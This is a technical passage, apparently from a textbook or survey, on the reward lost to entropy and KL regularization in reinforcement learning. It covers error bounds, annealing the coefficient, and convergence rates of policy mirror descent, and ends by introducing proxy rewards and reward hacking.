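The regularization error is easy to confuse with the difference between the optimal regularized and unregularized values. In the earlier state with Q-values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and an entropy bonus with τ = 0.5, the best action has a value of 1.0 and the regularized optimum averages 0.851, so the regularization error is 0.149. The optimal regularized value, however, is about 1.30, which is 0.30 higher than the unregularized value because it includes the bonus.

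Writing the regularizer as a KL penalty relative to uniform choice gives the same policy but lowers the regularized value by 0.5 × log 3, to about 0.75. The regularized value therefore depends on a constant that doesn't affect behaviour in this state. A designer who wants to know how much reward a regularizer loses has to measure the policy's reward without the regularization term.

### A bound proportional to the coefficient

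A short argument limits the regularization error for any KL penalty. Let V(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy from the starting state, and let K(π) be the discounted sum of its KL divergences from the reference along the way. The policy π* maximizes V, and π_τ maximizes V − τK. Then

V(π_τ) − τK(π_τ) ≥ V(π*) − τK(π*)

V(π*) − V(π_τ) ≤ τ ( K(π*) − K(π_τ) )

V(π*) − V(π_τ) ≤ τK(π*)

The first line holds because π_τ maximizes the reward minus the penalty. The second rearranges the first, and the third drops K(π_τ), which is never negative. If several policies maximize V, the one closest to the reference gives the tightest bound. The argument requires only that KL divergence is never negative, so it also works for many other penalties. Geist and colleagues had already given a bound proportional to τ for bounded regularizers in general.

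For Shannon entropy, the reference is uniform choice. No distribution over |A| actions has a divergence of more than log |A| from it, and a constant amount at every step adds up to that amount divided by 1 − γ. The bound becomes

regularization error ≤ τ log |A| / (1 − γ)

With τ = 0.001, 50 actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.39. Whether that is large depends on the task. If the policy can receive a reward of up to 1 at every step, its value can reach 100, and a loss of 0.39 is negligible. If the only reward is 1 after 100 steps, its discounted value is 0.37, so the bound doesn't rule out a policy that never receives it.

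### Exponential decay for entropy and KL penalties

When τ is small, the linear bound is often far larger than the actual error. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci prove that the error falls exponentially in 1/τ. Their result covers entropy and KL regularization in problems with finitely many states and actions, provided the reference policy gives every action some probability and the policies reach every state.

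The speed depends on the *gap* of an action that is not optimal, which is the amount by which its Q-value falls short of the best one in the same state when the policy acts optimally afterwards. The exponent Δ is the smallest gap in the whole problem:

Δ = min over s and non-optimal a of [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

Here V* and Q* are the optimal values without a regularizer. For τ up to 1, the regularization error is at most a constant times τ^(−c) e^(−Δ/τ) and at least another constant times τ^(γc) e^(−Δ/τ), where c is K(π*) from the linear bound. Apart from constants, these upper and lower bounds differ only by a power of τ, so no larger constant can replace Δ in the exponent.

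In the state with Q-values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the smallest gap is 0.2. The table compares the reward lost in this state with the linear bound, and shows how far the optimal value with a KL penalty for deviating from uniform choice falls below 1.0.

| τ | Reward lost | Shortfall of the KL-regularized value | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.254 | 0.549 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.097 | 0.110 |
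| 0.05 | 0.0036 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| 0.02 | 0.000009 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

As τ decreases from 0.05 to 0.02, the linear bound falls by a factor of 2.5 and the lost reward by a factor of about 400. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of the lost reward. It is nearly exact for the shift in value, because a nearly deterministic policy incurs almost the full penalty of τ log 3.

The same thing happens over many steps. If the delivery robot goes by the yard once and crosses the lobby from then on, it loses 10 out of 100, so Δ is 10. With a KL penalty relative to the coin toss and τ = 10, the robot loses about 25 and the linear bound is 69. With τ = 1, it loses about 0.008, but the bound is still 6.9.

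### The path of regularized optima

The proof follows the regularized optimum as the coefficient shrinks. Let t = 1/τ, and let π_t be the optimum for that coefficient. At t = 0 the penalty outweighs everything and π_t is the reference. As t grows, π_t moves towards an optimal policy, and its probabilities obey

d/dt log π_t(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q and V are the plain, unregularized values of π_t itself. An action's log-probability therefore rises at a rate equal to its current advantage.

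This follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which gives log π_t(a|s) as log π_ref(a|s) plus t times the difference between the regularized Q-value and the regularized value of the state. t times the regularized value is the maximum of tV − K over all policies. Its slope in t is V(π_t), because the change in the best policy has no first-order effect on the maximum, just as with the convex conjugate. By the same argument, the slope of t times the regularized Q-value is the plain Q-value of π_t. Subtracting the first slope from the second gives the equation.

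Müller and Cayci derive it from the geometry of policies. They show that the regularized optima lie on the path of steepest ascent for the unregularized reward, with distances measured as in the *natural policy gradient*, a method that scales each update by its effect on the action probabilities. A continuous version of that method therefore passes through the same policies, even though its objective has no regularizer.

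The exponential bound follows from the linear one. By the linear bound, π_t comes within c/t of the best possible value, so the advantage of a non-optimal action under π_t is at most −Δ + c/t. The action's log-probability therefore falls by at least Δ(t − 1) − c log t between 1 and t, which makes its probability at most t^c e^(−Δ(t−1)). A policy loses reward only when it takes non-optimal actions, so the total loss shrinks as fast as their probabilities do. The lower limit comes from the same equation, because the advantage of the non-optimal action closest to optimal cannot be much below −Δ.

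### When small gaps delay the fast decay

The factor τ^(−c) can make the exponential bound too loose to be useful until τ is very small. With 50 actions, γ = 0.99 and a deterministic optimal policy, c is 391. At τ = 0.001, τ^(−c) e^(−Δ/τ) is below 1 only if Δ is more than 2.7. For smaller gaps, the linear bound of 0.39 is more useful, even if the actual loss is much lower than either bound.

The actual loss also stays high until τ is well below the gaps. Suppose a single state repeats forever, with 50 actions, one of which earns 0.0031 more per step than the others. At τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the regularized optimum takes that action only 31% of the time. It loses 0.21 of the 0.31 that the action could add to the discounted return, which is more than half of the linear bound. At τ = 0.0003 the loss is only 0.0005. For any other τ, a problem with a gap of 3.1τ gives the same proportions, so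 a bound that ignores the gaps cannot be as small as half the linear one.

A near-tie between only two actions matters much less. The policy loses at most 0.28τ per visit, whatever the gap between them, because it either rarely takes the worse action or loses little by taking it. Larger losses come from many slightly inferior actions or from a near-tie at every step.

Long tasks tend to combine a small loss from each wasted step with a large total entropy bonus. At γ = 0.99, wasting one step before continuing optimally reduces the value by about 1%. If the program makes ten decisions in the time it used to make one, with γ adjusted to match, a wasted step loses about 0.1%. The entropy bonus per step stays the same unless the designer reduces τ, so the total bonus over a given period is ten times as large.

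If the reference policy makes the best action very unlikely, the loss also starts its fast decay only at a smaller β. When a language model's only rewarded answer has a reference probability of one in a million, the linear bound on the loss is 13.8β. The penalized optimum falls short of the maximum reward of 1 by 0.98 at β = 0.1 and by 0.002 at β = 0.05.

### Which optimal policy remains as τ goes to zero

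When several policies are optimal for the plain reward, the regularizer determines which one the regularized optimum approaches as the regularization shrinks to zero. Müller and Cayci prove that this limit is the optimal policy with the smallest K, which is the one closest to the reference over the whole run. With an entropy bonus, it is the optimal policy with the most entropy. In a single state with Q-values of 1, 1 and 0, an entropy bonus gives limiting action probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the reference probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the limit is 0.25, 0.75 and 0. For the same reason, the tiny penalty in Cheng and colleagues' model kept two valid strategies at their original ratio of 3:1.

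Over several steps, the choice also depends on later decisions. Suppose a robot can take either of two equally good corridors. The first leads to a junction where it has to turn right, and the second to a junction where both turns are equally good. With uniform choice as the reference and γ = 0.9, the limiting policy enters the first corridor only 35% of the time, because it then has to depart from uniform choice at the junction. In one theorem, Müller and Cayci describe the limit as giving equal probability to every optimal action in each state. That is correct for a single decision, but in this example it conflicts with their more general result.

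### Tsallis entropy and steeper penalties

How fast the error vanishes depends on the slope of h near zero probability, which also determines whether a policy can leave an action out. Tsallis entropy of index 2 has a finite slope there, so its error reaches exactly zero: the regularized optimum is the unregularized one if the best action in every state leads the others by at least 2τ in Q-value. The Tsallis bonus is zero for any policy that never randomizes, and moving a little probability away from the best action gains at most 2τ in bonus per unit of probability moved while losing at least as much in Q-value. The unregularized optimal values therefore also satisfy the regularized Bellman equation.

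This threshold does not depend on the number of actions. The linear bound on the error is at most τ/(1 − γ) for any number of actions, because the index-2 penalty varies by less than 1 within a state.

Some penalties lead to a larger loss of reward than Shannon entropy does. A log barrier on every action's probability, h(p) = −Σₐ log p(a), heavily penalizes making any action rare. The table gives the reward lost in the state with Q-values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.

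| Regularizer | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis entropy, index 2 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.149 | 0.024 | 0.0036 | 0.000009 |
| Log barrier on every action | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.085 | 0.038 |

With the log barrier, an action with a gap of g keeps a probability of about τ/g, so each inferior action adds about τ to the error, whatever the size of g. Müller and Cayci prove a more general result for penalties whose curvature grows like p^(−σ) as the probability p approaches zero, with σ greater than 1. The error shrinks in proportion to τ^(1/(σ−1)), which is τ² for σ = 1.5 and τ for the log barrier, where σ = 2.

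These rates don't make Tsallis entropy the better choice for exploration, because a policy that excludes an action collects no data that could correct a mistaken Q-value for that action.

### Continuous actions

Motor torques and steering angles vary continuously, so some actions are always almost as good as the best one, and there is no smallest gap in Q-value. Suppose a single decision is to choose a number a between −1 and 1, with Q-value −a² and an entropy bonus. For small τ, the optimal policy is close to a normal distribution with variance τ/2, and it loses τ/2 on average. With k such numbers to choose at once, it loses kτ/2. The loss stays proportional to τ as τ shrinks and never enters the exponential regime.

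The linear bound also fails if π* always takes one exact action. A uniform reference over an interval gives any single point zero probability, so K(π*) is infinite. Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2023) note in *A Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow for Entropy-Regularised Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces* that the best unregularized policy is often of this kind.

The three-line argument still works if we compare against a policy that spreads its choices over a short interval around the best action. In the example with −a² and τ = 0.01, an interval from −0.12 to 0.12 gives a bound of about 0.026, and the actual loss is 0.005. An unregularized optimum may not exist for continuous actions. Kerimkulov and colleagues find an optimal policy with the KL penalty without assuming that the costs or transitions are continuous, but they point out that the unregularized problem needs extra conditions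 of this sort.

### Control tasks in which entropy lowers performance

Precise control involves many decisions and a narrow range of good actions. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* how an entropy bonus can favour failure in such tasks. Their first example has two decisions, each a choice of a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, where a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other earns −20. A positive first action leads to a bad state, where every second action earns −1.

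Without regularization, the best policy goes to the good state and earns 1. But it has to stay within a tenth of the range there to avoid the −20, and this gives up entropy, whereas in the bad state it can choose completely at random. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the regularized value is −0.603 for choosing the good state and −0.304 for choosing the bad one, so the entropy bonus earned in the second state makes the bad state the better choice in the first.

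Soft actor-critic (SAC), which has an entropy bonus, learned to go to the bad state almost every time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that clips its updates, had no bonus here and learned the correct choice. The exact regularized optimum would choose the bad state only 57% of the time, for an average final reward of −0.15. SAC did worse than that optimum because its policy was a single bell-shaped curve, which settled over the wrong half of the range.

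In this problem the preference for the bad state disappears once τ is below 0.87. At τ = 0.2 the exact optimum would make the wrong choice about once in 2,000 attempts. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that a trap can exist for any given coefficient. They take a decision problem with continuous actions and insert extra states after a chosen one, each with some actions that continue as before and others that lead to a dead end. By adjusting these, they can make the regularized optimum in the chosen state follow any distribution, while the unregularized optimal policy stays the same. This doesn't contradict the convergence results, because those shrink τ on a fixed problem, while the trap is a problem built for a particular τ.

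The experiments compared SAC (with a coefficient of 0.2) to PPO on three demanding tasks, using five random seeds. A simulated vehicle had to follow a curve at high speed, a quadrotor had to follow a path by setting the speeds of its four rotors, and a four-legged robot had to walk using eight joints. SAC did worse on all three. In a simplified version of the quadrotor task, where the program controlled only total thrust and pitch, SAC learned quickly.

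To find the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of Q-values, without the entropy term, on SAC's own data. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the values with entropy favoured steering further away. Many actions are about equally bad off the track, so the policy can earn the entropy bonus by acting randomly and lose little reward. The values without entropy were highest in a small region of actions that brake and steer the vehicle back, which is what PPO did.

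They then changed SAC to use the plain Q-values wherever the two sets disagreed strongly, and called the result SAC-AdaEnt. It keeps the bonus for the current choice and drops only the bonus from later states. They made the same change to soft Q-learning. The table gives average returns with standard deviations. Higher returns are better, so the least negative number is best on the first two tasks. SAC usually does well on Hopper, one of the simulated robots Ahmed and colleagues used.

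| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, coefficient 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, coefficient tuned automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with the same change | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

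These comparisons are better evidence about entropy than comparing SAC with PPO, because those two algorithms differ in many other ways, including whether they reuse old data. The change improved both algorithms on both difficult tasks. However, results varied widely between runs, and SAC's gain on the vehicle was smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary SAC. Automatic tuning, which applies one coefficient to all states, improved results on the vehicle but worsened them on the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of Q-values across all actions is unrealistic when there are many motors.

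A rough calculation shows how much regularization can penalize precision. A policy that spreads its choices evenly over a share w of the possible actions has a divergence of log(1/w) from uniform choice. If a quadrotor had to keep each of its four rotor speeds within a band one tenth as wide as its full range, w would be 0.0001. At τ = 0.2, a quadrotor that stays in control would then receive about 1.8 less bonus per step than one that has already failed and can act at random.

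In the same experiments, SAC did much better than PPO on three tasks. In one, the program had to get around a wall to reach a goal. PPO's policy moved straight towards the goal, stopped in front of the wall and became less and less random, so it never found the way around. The unregularized optimum is better than the regularized one by definition, but an algorithm without a bonus may not reach it. A designer can therefore accept some regularization error in return for more reliable training, or reduce the coefficient later.

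Zhang and colleagues also list earlier studies of drone tracking, kart racing and obstacle avoidance in which SAC did worse than PPO. With KL penalties, Shah and colleagues' models scored lower as β rose, but their training stopped long before it could reach the regularized optimum.

### Another yardstick for limits and costs

For a safety limit, the right comparison is with the best policy that satisfies the limit, rather than with the unregularized optimum. In the earlier example, with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8 and a 10% cap on the probability of the better action, the best policy within the cap has an expected value of 0.82. The log barrier's policy at τ = 0.001 has an expected value of 0.819, a loss of only 0.001. Its shortfall from the unregularized optimum is 0.181, and shrinking τ cannot bring that below 0.18 because the cap alone accounts for 0.18.

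In this example, the loss from the barrier equals τ for any τ up to 0.02. For a single decision with m such caps, a standard result in convex optimization shows that the barrier loss is at most mτ. The remaining loss of 0.18 comes from the cap itself, and whether to accept it is a decision about safety.

The linear bound still holds when a designer adds an entropy or KL term within a safety limit, because its proof compares two policies and doesn't assume that every policy is allowed. If π* is the best policy within the limit and π_τ is the regularized optimum within the same limit, π_τ earns at most τK(π*) less reward than π*.

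When a policy's average cost is limited, an evaluation has to report both the shortfall in reward and the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. In the example of the robot that drives fast or slowly, the best policy with an average cost of at most 5 earns 7 per trip. A policy that drives fast on 60% of trips earns 7.6, but its average cost is 6. Reporting only the reward would make this policy look better than the optimum, even though it violates the limit.

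When someone actually pays for a resource, such as the delivery robot's electricity, the right standard is the best achievable reward after subtracting the charge. Adding an entropy bonus introduces a regularization error relative to that standard.

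## Choosing, adapting and removing the coefficient

When a regularizer is only a training aid, the regularization error is a reason to make τ as small as possible. But a larger τ usually helps training approach its optimum faster and tolerate errors along the way. A designer can pick a fixed compromise, let an algorithm adjust τ, or start with a large value and shrink it.

### One step of policy mirror descent

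Each step of policy mirror descent estimates the Q-values Qₖ of the current policy πₖ and then, in every state, balances them against the penalty τh and the distance from πₖ, which has a weight of 1/η. With an entropy bonus and KL divergence as the distance, the new policy has a simple formula:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s)^α exp( (1 − α) Qₖ(s, a) / τ ), where α = 1/(1 + ητ)

In the earlier state, the Q-values are 1.0, 0.8 and 0. With τ = 0.5 and η = 2, α = 0.5. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, the first step changes them to 0.457, 0.374 and 0.168. The second gives 0.509, 0.377 and 0.114, and the third 0.532, 0.375 and 0.093. The regularized optimum is 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075. Each step halves the remaining difference between the policy's log-ratios between actions and those of the optimum.

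The formula also shows why regularization speeds up learning. The policy depends on a weighted average of all the Q-values estimated so far, and the weight of an estimate shrinks by a factor of α in every later round. This helps because early estimates describe poor policies. Without a regularizer, α is 1, so the log-probabilities are a plain sum of past Q-values and the first estimate counts as much as the latest one.

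When τ is small, α is close to 1 unless the step size η is large. With η = 1 and τ = 0.001, an estimate takes about 700 rounds to lose half its weight.

### How many steps the guarantee requires

Zhan and colleagues turn this fading into a convergence rate. In each round, the error of the running average is at most α times its old error plus 1 − α times the error of the newest Q-values. Apart from a term that dies out, the error of the newest Q-values is at most γ times that of the average that produced the policy. The error therefore shrinks by a factor of at least

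α + (1 − α)γ = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − γ)

per round, and the number of rounds needed to bring the regularized Q-values within ε of the optimum is at most about

(1 + ητ) / ( ητ (1 − γ) ) × log(1/ε)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is about 1,400 rounds when η = 1/τ, but about 690,000 when η = 1 and τ = 0.001. These figures leave out the size of the initial error, which enters through the logarithm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, and including an initial error of that size nearly doubles the first figure.

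The bound depends on η and τ only through their product, so a designer with exact Q-values could offset a small τ with a large step size η. As η goes to infinity, the distance term disappears, the bound falls to about 690 rounds, and the algorithm becomes the regularized policy iteration of Geist and colleagues.

The bound can also be very pessimistic, because a policy can be good at the task long before it is close to the regularized optimum. In the state with three actions, with η = 1, τ = 0.001 and fixed Q-values, the odds of the second action against the first fall to about one in 1,000 after 35 rounds. The policy then loses only 0.0002 in reward, although its log-ratios have covered just 3% of the distance to that optimum.

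### Errors in the value estimates

When the Q-values are only estimates, the error stops shrinking at a floor, which Zhan and colleagues calculate. Suppose every estimated Q-value is within δ of the true one and the algorithm solves the maximization in each state exactly. For a strongly convex regularizer such as negative entropy, the floor is at most

γ/(1 − γ) × ( 2 + γδ / (τ(1 − γ)) ) × δ

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the floor is 0.3 at τ = 0.1, 1.2 at τ = 0.01 and 10 at τ = 0.001. If values can reach 100, an error of 0.3 is negligible, but 10 may be significant. A smaller coefficient therefore requires more accurate Q-values as well as more rounds.

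Xi and colleagues list a bound on the policy's sensitivity that reflects the same problem. In the earlier example, estimation errors changed two Q-values from 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.89 and 0.91. At τ = 0.5, the worse action then receives 51% of the probability that the regularized optimum gives to these two actions. Its share rises to 88% at τ = 0.01, and at τ = 0.001 the better action's share is about two in a billion.

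For regularizers without strong convexity, the bound on the floor also depends on the step size η. With the same γ and δ, the bound is about 39 when η = 1/τ. When η = 1 and τ = 0.001, it is far above 100, which is too large to guarantee anything.

These bounds cover the worst case, in which the errors can all push in the same direction. If the errors are independent from round to round, a small step also averages out more of the noise, which the bounds do not take into account. The running average has 58% of the noise of a single estimate at α = 0.5, because the latest rounds dominate it, and about 2% at α = 0.999. A large step reaches the optimum in fewer rounds but makes the policy follow the noise in the latest batch of data.

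### One critic update per policy step

The count of 1,400 rounds also leaves out the work of estimating Q-values in each round. Each application of the Bellman equation for the current policy multiplies the error by γ, so at γ = 0.99 a thousandfold reduction takes about 690 applications. Over 1,400 rounds, that would be almost a million applications.

Chen and colleagues prove that a single application per round is enough. Their algorithm keeps a *critic*, a table of Q-value estimates, and carries it from one policy to the next. After each policy step it makes one *temporal-difference update*, which moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the critic's current discounted value for the next state. If a robot receives 10 for an action and the critic's value for the next state is 60, the new estimate at γ = 0.9 is 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. The value of the next state includes its penalty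 τh. The critic is usually out of date because the algorithm moves to the next policy before it has fully evaluated the current one.

The value still converges at a linear rate, meaning that the bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round. For full updates, the factor is

max( γ, 1/(1 + ητ) )

The rate thus depends on whichever is slower, the critic's convergence or the fading of old estimates. In the bound of Zhan and colleagues, the two delays multiply. The table compares the number of rounds under both bounds for a thousandfold reduction at γ = 0.99, ignoring the initial error in each.

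| Step size and coefficient | Zhan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1/τ | 1,400 | 690 |
| η = 1, τ = 0.1 | 7,600 | 690 |
| η = 1, τ = 0.01 | 70,000 | 690 |
| η = 1, τ = 0.001 | 690,000 | 6,900 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. Zhan and colleagues bound the largest error over all states and actions, while the figures for Chen and colleagues refer to the average shortfall in value over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run. For any other distribution of starting states, the theorem of Chen and colleagues gives somewhat weaker constants, and the last figure rises to about 12,000. Their theorem also requires a regularizer that is finite for every distribution, which excludes the log barriers and indicator functions of safety limits that Zhan and colleagues cover.

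The figures also assume that the algorithm knows the rules of the environment and updates every state and action equally in each round. Chen and colleagues therefore analyse a second version, which learns from one continuous run of experience, without resets or a simulator that can start from any state. For a fixed τ and a strongly convex regularizer, the number of steps of experience it needs for an expected shortfall of ε is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

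1 / ( (1 − γ)⁵ σ ε )

where σ is the share of time that the data-collecting policy spends on its rarest combination of state and action. Halving the target error doubles the data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000, so the guarantee is far from practical for long tasks.

In this version, a separate fixed policy collects the data and has to try every action in every state. The learned policy does not affect which data are collected, so even with a small τ, the learner still gets data about actions that the learned policy rarely takes. Exploration is a reason for a large τ mainly when the learned policy also collects the data.

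### Reward scale

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ, because maximizing 2V − τK, where V is the expected reward and K the accumulated penalty, gives the same policy as maximizing V − (τ/2)K. When each delivery earned 10, the delivery robot with an entropy bonus crossed the lobby with probability 0.77 at τ = 10. If an engineer rescales the rewards so that each delivery earns 1, the same policy requires τ = 1. If τ stayed at 10, the robot would cross the lobby with probability close to 0.5.

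A coefficient that works on one task is a poor guide to the right one for another, even with the same algorithm and regularizer. Some training programs also rescale rewards during training, which changes the effective coefficient without anyone editing it. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a language model solves a problem half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantage doubles. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantage is multiplied by about 4.6. A separate KL penalty with a fixed β is therefore less than half as strong relative to the reward on the second problem as on the first.

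### A target for entropy instead of a coefficient

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm with an entropy bonus from the previous section, has a widely used version that adjusts τ automatically. The designer sets a target entropy, and after each batch of data the program changes τ roughly as follows:

τ ← max( 0, τ + step × (target entropy − measured entropy) )

The coefficient rises while the policy's entropy is below the target and falls while it is above. The multiplier on a cost limit follows the same rule, with a maximum cost in place of a minimum entropy.

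The method solves the problem of reward scale. For Q-values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0 and a target of 0.5, τ settles at about 0.14, and the policy takes the best action 80% of the time. If all rewards double, τ settles at about 0.28 and the policy stays the same.

But the designer still has to choose the target, and the right one depends on the task. The same target can reduce reward much more when one action is clearly best than when several are nearly equal. Suppose the second action is worth 0.1 instead of 0.8, so that only one action is any good. To keep its entropy at 0.5, the policy must now take a poor action about 14% of the time. It loses 0.13 in reward, compared with 0.04 in the first case.

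For continuous actions, a common default entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions. For a single action between −1 and 1, the target is therefore −1, which is the entropy of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.09, or of a uniform distribution over 18% of the range. In the two-decision example of Zhang, Chang and Gao, the second action had to stay inside a band covering 10% of the range to avoid a heavy loss. The highest entropy within that band is −1.6, which is below the target.

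The target usually applies to the average over states, so a policy can act precisely in some states if it is random enough in others. But the same τ applies in every state. Automatic tuning also had mixed results in experiments by Zhang, Chang and Gao.

A fixed target also keeps the finished policy random. The coefficient τ falls to zero only if the policy meets the target without a bonus, for instance because several actions are equally good. Otherwise, some regularization error remains however long training lasts. To remove it, the designer has to lower the target over time or switch off the randomness when using the policy.

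### Shrinking the coefficient in stages

*Annealing* means starting with a large coefficient and reducing it during training. Zhan and colleagues analyse a schedule that starts at τ = 1, runs policy mirror descent for a set number of rounds, halves τ and continues from the last solution.

Continuing from the last solution needs care, because the same Q-values imply a different policy at the new coefficient. With an entropy bonus, log-probabilities equal Q/τ plus a constant. Halving τ with the same Q-values therefore squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. At τ = 0.5, the optimum in the state with three actions is 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075. Squaring and rescaling these gives the optimum for τ = 0.25, about 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. In a problem with many steps, the Q-values also change with τ, so each stage has to correct them.

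At the end of each stage, the policy's unregularized Q-values are within 3τB/(1 − γ) of optimal, where B bounds the size of h. The designer can stop as soon as the policy is good enough, without choosing a final τ in advance.

The schedule does little to speed up training, however. Suppose γ = 0.99, η = 1, there are 50 actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Going from τ = 1 to τ = 1/1,024 takes 11 stages and about 1.4 million rounds, half of them in the last stage. A single run at τ = 1/1,024 reaches the same guaranteed accuracy in about 680,000 rounds, according to the bound for a fixed coefficient. Zhan and colleagues prove an advantage of only a logarithmic factor for their schedule, which outweighs the extra rounds in the earlier stages only when the required accuracy is very strict.

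There is little reason to anneal τ for speed when Q-values are exact. The case for annealing is stronger when they are inexact, because a large τ makes the policy less sensitive to poor estimates, which are most common early in training. It also keeps the policy trying different actions while the estimates improve.

Even an algorithm without a regularizer anneals in a sense. With KL divergence as the distance and a uniform starting policy, the policy after k rounds is optimal for the average of the Q-values so far plus an entropy bonus with τ = 1/(ηk), so at η = 1, τ falls to 0.001 after a thousand rounds. Chen and colleagues show that with a constant step size and no regularizer, the guaranteed average shortfall falls only in proportion to 1/k. If the step size grows by a factor of at least 1/γ each round, the bound is multiplied by γ each round, which is as fast as with a regularizer. The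 growing steps reduce the influence of early estimates, as the regularizer does at a constant step size.

### Choosing the coefficient for a fixed training budget

A designer who uses one coefficient throughout a run has to balance two errors. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci add them up for the natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus. After k rounds, and apart from constants and powers of τ, the total loss of reward is at most

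e^(−Δ/τ) + e^(−ητk/2)

The first term is the regularization error, with Δ again the smallest gap in Q-value. The second is the error from stopping after k rounds. Shrinking τ reduces the first and increases the second. The two exponents are equal at

τ = √( 2Δ / (ηk) )

and the error is then about e^(−√(Δηk/2)), again apart from powers of ηk. It falls exponentially in the square root of the number of rounds. The earlier analysis, which used the linear bound on the regularization error, guaranteed only an error proportional to log(k)/(ηk).

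Suppose Δ = 0.2 and ηk = 1,000. The best coefficient is τ = 0.02, where the regularization error and the error from stopping early both have an exponent of −10 and are about 0.00005 each. If τ is five times too large, the regularization error rises to about 0.14, and further training at that coefficient can't reduce it. The error from stopping early rises to the same level if τ is five times too small. Four times as much training halves the best coefficient to 0.01 and doubles both exponents to −20.

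A designer rarely knows Δ before solving the problem, but Müller and Cayci point out that setting τ proportional to 1/√(ηk) still gives the square-root rate, with a different constant in the exponent.

This result holds for a single τ chosen to fit the budget. It does not show that shrinking τ during a run achieves the same rate, or that regularization is the fastest method when Q-values are exact. Müller and Cayci prove that the error of the natural policy gradient without a regularizer falls exponentially in k itself, which is eventually much faster. They also cite work in which shrinking τ exponentially while raising the step size reduces the error by a factor of γ per round. Unregularized policy mirror descent can also match that rate, which is known to be optimal.

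### Shrinking too early or too late

If τ shrinks while the Q-values are still wrong, the policy can settle on the wrong actions, and it may recover slowly even once the estimates are correct. Suppose η = 1, τ is close to zero, and for 100 rounds the estimates favour the worse of two actions by 0.5. The log-ratio of the two actions' probabilities then moves by 50 in the wrong direction. If the better action's true Q-value is 0.2 higher, the policy needs about 250 rounds of correct estimates to return to where it was.

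Shrinking τ too late wastes training, because the policy cannot do better than the regularized optimum for its current τ. It can also leave the learner with data mostly from the wrong states. In the two-decision example, soft actor-critic almost always went to the bad state at τ = 1. Shrinking τ below 0.87 makes the good state the better choice, but by then the learner may have little experience of the precise action that the good state requires.

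To check the coefficient τ, one can save the policy, continue training from it with τ and with τ/2, and compare the rewards without the bonus, using the same amount of randomness at test time. If the runs with τ/2 do better, the coefficient was probably still too large. If they do worse, or their results vary much more between random seeds, the Q-values are probably not accurate enough for a smaller coefficient. Each setting needs several runs, since a difference between two runs could be chance.

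### A schedule for each purpose

Whether the coefficient should shrink at all depends on why the regularizer is there.

| Purpose of the regularizer | What to do with the coefficient | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration or easier optimization | Anneal it towards zero | Plain reward of the finished policy, without added randomness |
| Variety in the finished system | Keep it, or set a target | Variety among good outputs, together with reward |
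| Log barrier for a cap on an action | Shrink it to reduce the safety margin, but keep it above zero | The action's highest probability in any state, and reward compared with the best policy within the cap |
| Budget for a cumulative cost | Let the multiplier adjust to the limit | Cost and reward together, including the worst runs |
| Price of a resource | Raise it to the real price during training, then keep it | Reward minus the real cost |
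| Reference policy as a training aid | Lower it, or move the reference | Final scores on the task |
| Reference policy as protection for behaviour outside the reward | Keep it, with a fixed reference | The protected behaviour itself, such as refusals of dangerous requests |

In the first row, the regularized value is a poor measure of progress because it changes whenever τ does. It can fall as the entropy bonus shrinks, even though the robot delivers more parcels. In the row on resource prices, the plain reward is misleading because it usually falls as the price rises to its real level.

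When one term serves two purposes, the designer can treat its coefficient as the sum of two parts, one for each purpose. A system that proposes routes to dispatchers might use τ = 0.5 early in training, with 0.4 for exploration and 0.1 for variety in the finished system. The exploration part then shrinks to zero, and the variety part stays. To choose the variety part, the designer has to look at how useful the proposed routes are to the dispatchers, because the training reward alone does not measure this.

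## When the training reward is only a proxy for the intended goal

The regularization error measures lost training reward, which is a real loss only if the training reward is correct. Often the training reward is a *proxy* that only approximates the *true reward*, which would express the designer's goal exactly. A policy may maximize the proxy by exploiting its errors, a failure called *reward hacking*. A regularizer that keeps the policy from fully maximizing the proxy can then increase the true reward.

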